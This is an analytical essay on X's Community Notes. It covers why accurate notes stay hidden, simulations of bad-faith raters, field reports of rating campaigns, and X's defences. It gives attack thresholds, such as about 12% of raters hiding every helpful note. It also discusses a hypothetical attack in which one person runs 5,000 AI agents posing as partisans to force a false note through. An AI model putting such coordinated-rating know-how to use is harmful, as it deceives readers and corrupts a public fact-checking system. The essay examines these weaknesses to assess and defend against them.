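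The real data showed the same pattern. These notes had low intercepts in both the one-dimensional and two-dimensional models, so adding a dimension would not get them published unless X also changed the rule. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present test, while accepting agreement across either would be looser. Andreou and Sirivianos take no position on which is better, or on whether X should show these notes, some of which may simply be less helpful.

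The second dimension probably reflects something lasting about raters. The researchers estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine. For both topics, the second dimension improved the predictions more than the first did. This doesn't confirm that the dimension is trust, and part of it may reflect region or language.

A better model of trust might also do little to help the notes in the US election audits. Andreou and Sirivianos found that election notes divided raters almost entirely along left–right lines. DiResta blames the Los Angeles deadlock on distrust so deep that more evidence can't overcome it. She may be right about the people involved, but on elections that distrust seems to follow party lines, which the current model already represents.

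The problem also appears outside the United States. Andreou and Sirivianos report that a 13-country study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) found that Community Notes systematically undermoderates polarising content around elections. They say the study also found that X's single viewpoint factor matches an independent left–right scale and partly reflects hostility to elites.

### Do the hidden notes deserve showing?

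Baxter has replied that not every proposed note deserves to appear. Some evidence supports him. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes matched their author's political leaning, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and eight of the Los Angeles notes defended a falsehood. His reply is a good answer to anyone who treats DDIA's 90% as a failure rate, but it doesn't answer CCDH or DiResta, who identified accurate notes that X had withheld.

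After the CCDH report, Coleman told the Associated Press that the programme keeps a "high bar". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job*, he added that hundreds of election notes had appeared on thousands of posts in the previous month and received tens of millions of views. These figures show that the system was producing election notes, but they can't rebut a finding about coverage because they don't include the number of misleading posts without a note.

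There is better evidence that the high bar keeps out false notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Matthew Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The study assessed only notes that X had shown, so it doesn't measure how many accurate notes were withheld.

Baxter also argues that objective notes still pass on polarised topics. Some clearly do, since 7.4% of the election notes that Andreou and Sirivianos examined were published, which is more than 9,000 notes. But notes on scams passed almost four times as often, and the Los Angeles notes did not pass despite official vote counts. Part of the gap may exist because people write worse notes about politics, and publication rates alone can't rule that out.

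Baxter's most basic reply is that a note without agreement has limited use, because the people who most need the correction will reject it. The team's own 2022 survey gives this some support, because the notes that bridging favoured persuaded more people than those the supermajority rule favoured. But the supermajority notes still had a substantial effect, and a note that fails to persuade committed believers might inform readers who have no opinion yet.

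Coleman argues that if X showed notes that many people considered unfair, those people would in the long term stop trusting the programme, including its good notes. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Miller and colleagues cite Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), who showed that notes with specific context increase trust in fact-checks more than generic misinformation flags do, but that study compared notes with flags. To test Coleman's claim, researchers would need to show some users accurate notes that had failed the bridging test and measure whether those users trusted later notes less. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Andreou and Sirivianos cite such an experiment.

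Withholding accurate notes may also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, who found that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. The study did not examine Community Notes, but if readers of X react the same way, each visible note could make false posts without notes slightly more believable.

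## Simulations and field reports of biased and coordinated rating

Audits can't establish why raters rejected an accurate note, because nobody knows what the raters were thinking. Truong and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. They gave each note a true helpfulness, each rater a true leniency, and both a true political lean, then generated about 1.84 million ratings and ran X's open-source code on them. Because they knew how helpful each note truly was, they could count the code's mistakes.

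In the simulation, a note counts as helpful if its true values meet the basic test for display. The suppression rate is the share of these helpful notes that stay hidden, and the pollution rate is the share of displayed notes that are not helpful. Neither rate measures factual accuracy, because the artificial notes make no claims.

### Mistakes with honest raters

In a preliminary run, 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The suppression rate was only 1.3%, and the pollution rate was 7.0%.

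For the main runs, the researchers copied the uneven pattern of real ratings. The average note had ratings from about 92 people, fewer than 1% of the raters. Although every rater was still honest, the suppression rate was above 40% in all reported conditions, but in their discussion the researchers give 30–40% for the mildest case. The rate passed 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency.

Missing ratings are the most likely cause. When few people rate a note, the algorithm can easily treat low ratings from a harsh group of raters as a sign that the note is bad, and regularisation also holds down the note's score. But the preliminary run also used notes with a narrower range of quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing ratings.

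The designers of the rule expected some suppression, since they preferred hiding good notes to showing bad ones. The pollution rate, which was also 30–40% in the mildest case and almost 80% when the notes were highly polarised, is harder to reconcile with that aim. But many of these errors were probably small. In the mildest case, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared.

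The researchers tuned the simulation to match the mix of Helpful and Not Helpful ratings in the real data. Many other settings would have matched that mix equally well, and the error rates depend heavily on the settings. The 40% figure is therefore evidence that honest raters can leave many helpful notes hidden, but it isn't an estimate of how many helpful notes X hides.

### Raters who act in bad faith

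Truong and colleagues then added raters who judged poor notes honestly but reversed their ratings on notes good enough to display. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, every helpful note stayed hidden and every displayed note was unhelpful. When these raters reversed their ratings only about 70% of the time, the same failure required more than 20% of raters.

The cause was X's filter, which removes raters who often disagree with the algorithm's verdicts. It removed most bad-faith raters while they were rare. Once they made up around 12% of raters, they began to change the verdicts, so their ratings agreed with the verdicts and the filter kept them.

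In another set of runs, the bad-faith raters attacked only notes that leaned one way. Once they made up about 20% of all raters, every helpful note on that side stayed hidden, while notes on the other side were unaffected. Between 5% and 19% was enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they rated. The researchers call the bad-faith raters coordinated, but these raters only share a target and never communicate. Partisans acting independently would have the same effect if they rejected notes they recognised as helpful.

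Truong and colleagues describe only one defence against abuse, the filter on raters. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) lists several more in the production system, including detection of people who rate suspiciously alike and a requirement that each side supply at least four Helpful ratings. The 12% threshold therefore applies to the core algorithm with one filter, and the full system might break down at a different point.

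The 12% threshold is also a share of all raters, which would be about 138,000 of the 1.15 million raters in the real dataset. Any real campaign would probably be much smaller but concentrated on a few posts, and the simulation doesn't model that.

### Notes that appear and then vanish

Real ratings can show how often notes lose support, but not why. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* covers 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost Helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by verified or widely followed authors.

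The researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared. The number of ratings rose by 89.5% for notes that later vanished and by 17.3% for notes that stayed. Most of the new ratings were positive, but people whose past ratings tended to conflict with the note writer's became more negative, especially towards notes that later vanished. These opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight-hour window. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings that opponents gave after display, the scores of the vanished notes rose more than those of other notes.

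They conclude that notes disappear mainly because of ideological or strategic rating and less because of poor quality. The rerun is weak evidence for this, because it removes the people most likely to dislike a note, which will raise the note's score whether those people are prejudiced or right, and bridging depends on their ratings. The researchers also found that opponents marked down notes that cited high-quality sources, which makes bad sourcing a less likely explanation, but they didn't check whether the notes were accurate.

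The 30% figure may also be out of date, because the data end in July 2024, eight months before the documentation that describes X's waiting period for notes that seem likely to lose their status.

### The most active raters

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth of raters were also the most politically divided and leaned towards Republicans overall.

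The researchers then deleted the ratings of the most active raters and ran X's code again. Without the top 10 raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3.0%) lost Helpful status, and 7,768 notes lost Not Helpful status. Without the top 10,000, the overlap between the new and original sets of Not Helpful notes fell to 69%. The paper describes these 10,000 people as about 0.007% of raters, but they are about 0.8% of the 1.3 million raters in the data.

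Ten raters having this much influence is striking, but it isn't evidence that they abused it. The 4,587 notes disappeared when the ten raters' ratings were deleted, so those raters had probably helped to get them published. Deleting any large batch of ratings also leaves the algorithm with less evidence, and Nudo and colleagues don't report deleting the same number of ratings at random for comparison. X has a safeguard against a few raters having too much influence. According to Selvam and colleagues, it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then fall short must gather more ratings.

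The measure of political lean has a similar weakness. Nudo and colleagues inferred raters' lean from how they rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, so a rater who honestly believed that one party posted more falsehoods would look partisan.

### Telling disagreement from organisation

The public data record how each person rated a note, when, and for what stated reasons, but not raters' motives or conversations with each other. Suppose 20 people mark a note Not Helpful within an hour of its appearance. Their ratings would look the same whether someone asked them to do it or they follow the post's author, have just seen the note, and sincerely think it is wrong.

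Patterns across many notes are ambiguous in the same way. Nudo and colleagues found that raters keep returning to notes on the same authors. In their model, the number of authors per rater levels off at about 427, compared with 970 when they shuffled the authors at random. That could reflect deliberate targeting, but people also mostly rate what appears in their feeds. *Consensus Stability* acknowledges that its data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordination, so evidence of coordination has to come from somewhere other than the ratings.

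The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found appeals for coordinated rating on Telegram. Its report *Get Noted* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a channel called Shadow of Ezra with more than 160,000 subscribers. The channel had made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug use on X, and in March 2025 it asked its subscribers to rate down a note on that post. The note had reached Helpful status about three hours after it was proposed, but about 24 hours later it had lost that status. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another one.

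The appeals are direct evidence that people tried to organise votes, but the evidence that they succeeded is much weaker. One note disappeared after one appeal, and roughly 30% of displayed notes in the earlier data disappeared anyway. CJR doesn't say how many subscribers were contributors or how many of them rated the note. A better test would be to compare what happened to the notes in the other 20 cases with what happened to similar notes that nobody had campaigned against.

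The news site Indicator investigated five accounts active during the 2024 UK general election. The accounts rated down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by then prime minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They also wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two were active almost exclusively during the election. Indicator does not know who ran the operation, and says the accounts' arguments were sometimes correct.

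The identical wording and the timing make coordination likely in this case. The Not Helpful ratings alone would not have been enough to show that. Indicator also found that notes on these posts lost Helpful status more often than usual. Part of that difference may have had other causes, since *Consensus Stability* found that notes on political posts and on widely followed accounts are generally less stable.

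Five votes are also few compared with the average of about 183 ratings on displayed notes in the *Consensus Stability* data, so five opponents would usually matter only when a note was already close to the threshold. But Selvam and colleagues found that, in the core algorithm, a handful of hostile ratings would be enough to bring many displayed notes below the threshold. Rerunning X's code without the five accounts would show which notes they actually removed.

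### Baxter's answer at TED

Audrey Tang, who hosted the TED conversation, asked Baxter about a more ambitious attack, in which one person runs 5,000 AI agents, some posing as left-wing and some as right-wing. The agents behave normally until an election, then all agree on a note that "corrects" something true.

Baxter said first that a simpler attack, in which many people with the same view pile onto a false note, would fail because of the agreement rule. For the attack that Tang described, he listed further defences:

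- Contributors need a verified phone number from a trusted carrier.
- X looks for people who have rated very similarly in the past and may treat them as one person.
- X compares random samples of raters with people who chose to rate a note themselves.
- Raters have reputations, which limit the influence of low-quality ones.
- Incorrect notes attract attention, and new raters quickly vote them down.

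Published documents support most of this list. Twitter announced the phone requirement in 2022. According to *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page in the official Community Notes guide, raters must make at least 10 ratings before their ratings may count, and the system filters out contributors whose scores are too low. Selvam and colleagues describe the check for similar raters a little differently from Baxter, saying that X can discard the suspicious ratings or recalculate a note's score without them to see whether the score changes a lot.

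Selvam and colleagues also describe the comparison with random samples, which X introduced as a result of their research. X sometimes asks contributors to rate particular notes. If a note's score among those raters differs too much from its overall score, the note can't become Helpful. An attacker can't choose who gets asked, so most of the attacker's accounts wouldn't affect this second score. They estimate that sampling 1% of contributors would multiply the number of accounts an attacker needs by 100.

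Baxter had good reason not to rely on the agreement rule alone. In the same paper, he and his co-authors tested the core algorithm on real notes less than two weeks old. They found that fewer than 10 coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold for display. None of the notes that already scored low enough to be Not Helpful could be pushed over it with so few ratings. The test shows that accounts posing as opponents can fake the agreement that bridging requires. It doesn't measure how easy the attack would be on X, because it leaves out the additional safeguards and the honest raters who would respond once a note appeared. Selvam and colleagues have not published a test of the complete system against thousands of AI agents.

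### Blocking is easier than publishing

Tang's question and Baxter's answer were about getting a false note shown, but the simulation and both reported campaigns are mostly about raters hiding a true note.

The worked example with two camps helps explain why the difference matters. If everyone in one camp approves of a false note and everyone in the other rejects it, its intercept is only 0.3, too low for the note to be shown however large the first camp is. This is why one-sided pile-ons fail. The same arithmetic applies to true notes, so either camp can block one by rejecting it unanimously, even if everyone in the other camp supports it.

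Most of the defences don't correct this imbalance:

| Defence | Effect on a false note | Effect on a true note under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rule | Hides it if only one side approves | Lets one side block it |
| Verified phone numbers | Make fake supporters more expensive | Make fake opponents more expensive |
| Detection of similar raters | Can discard organised support | Can discard organised opposition |
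| Random samples of raters | Can stop it from being shown | Can't restore it |
| Rater reputation | Removes unreliable supporters | Removes unreliable opponents, unless they are numerous enough to sway verdicts |
| Correction after display | Can remove it | Can remove it too |

The minimum number of Helpful ratings from each side and the check on highly active raters also work only by holding notes back. The system therefore has more safeguards against showing false notes than against suppressing true ones. Phone checks do little against real people who answer a public appeal with their own accounts. Detecting similar raters is more promising, but it has to distinguish organised opponents from people who honestly share an opinion. In the simulation with targeted attacks, most of the raters the reputation filter removed were honest.

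Baxter values the openness to revision because it lets the system correct mistakes, and he pointed out that a note can become wrong as news develops. Revision also appears to remove many accurate notes. If all displayed notes were as accurate as the COVID-19 and vaccine notes that Allen and colleagues examined, 3% would be wrong. Since 30% vanished, at least nine in ten of the vanished notes would then have been accurate. This is a rough inference, because the study covered one subject and the notes that vanish may be worse than average. Removing some accurate notes is also justified, for example because they are unnecessary.

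X gives displayed notes some protection. In some cases, a note that became Helpful at an intercept of 0.40 keeps that status until its intercept falls below 0.39, which is a small margin against a determined group. Locking a note's status after two weeks protects it more, because later campaigns can't remove a note that is still on display by then. The lock also fixes the status of notes that opponents have kept hidden for those two weeks.
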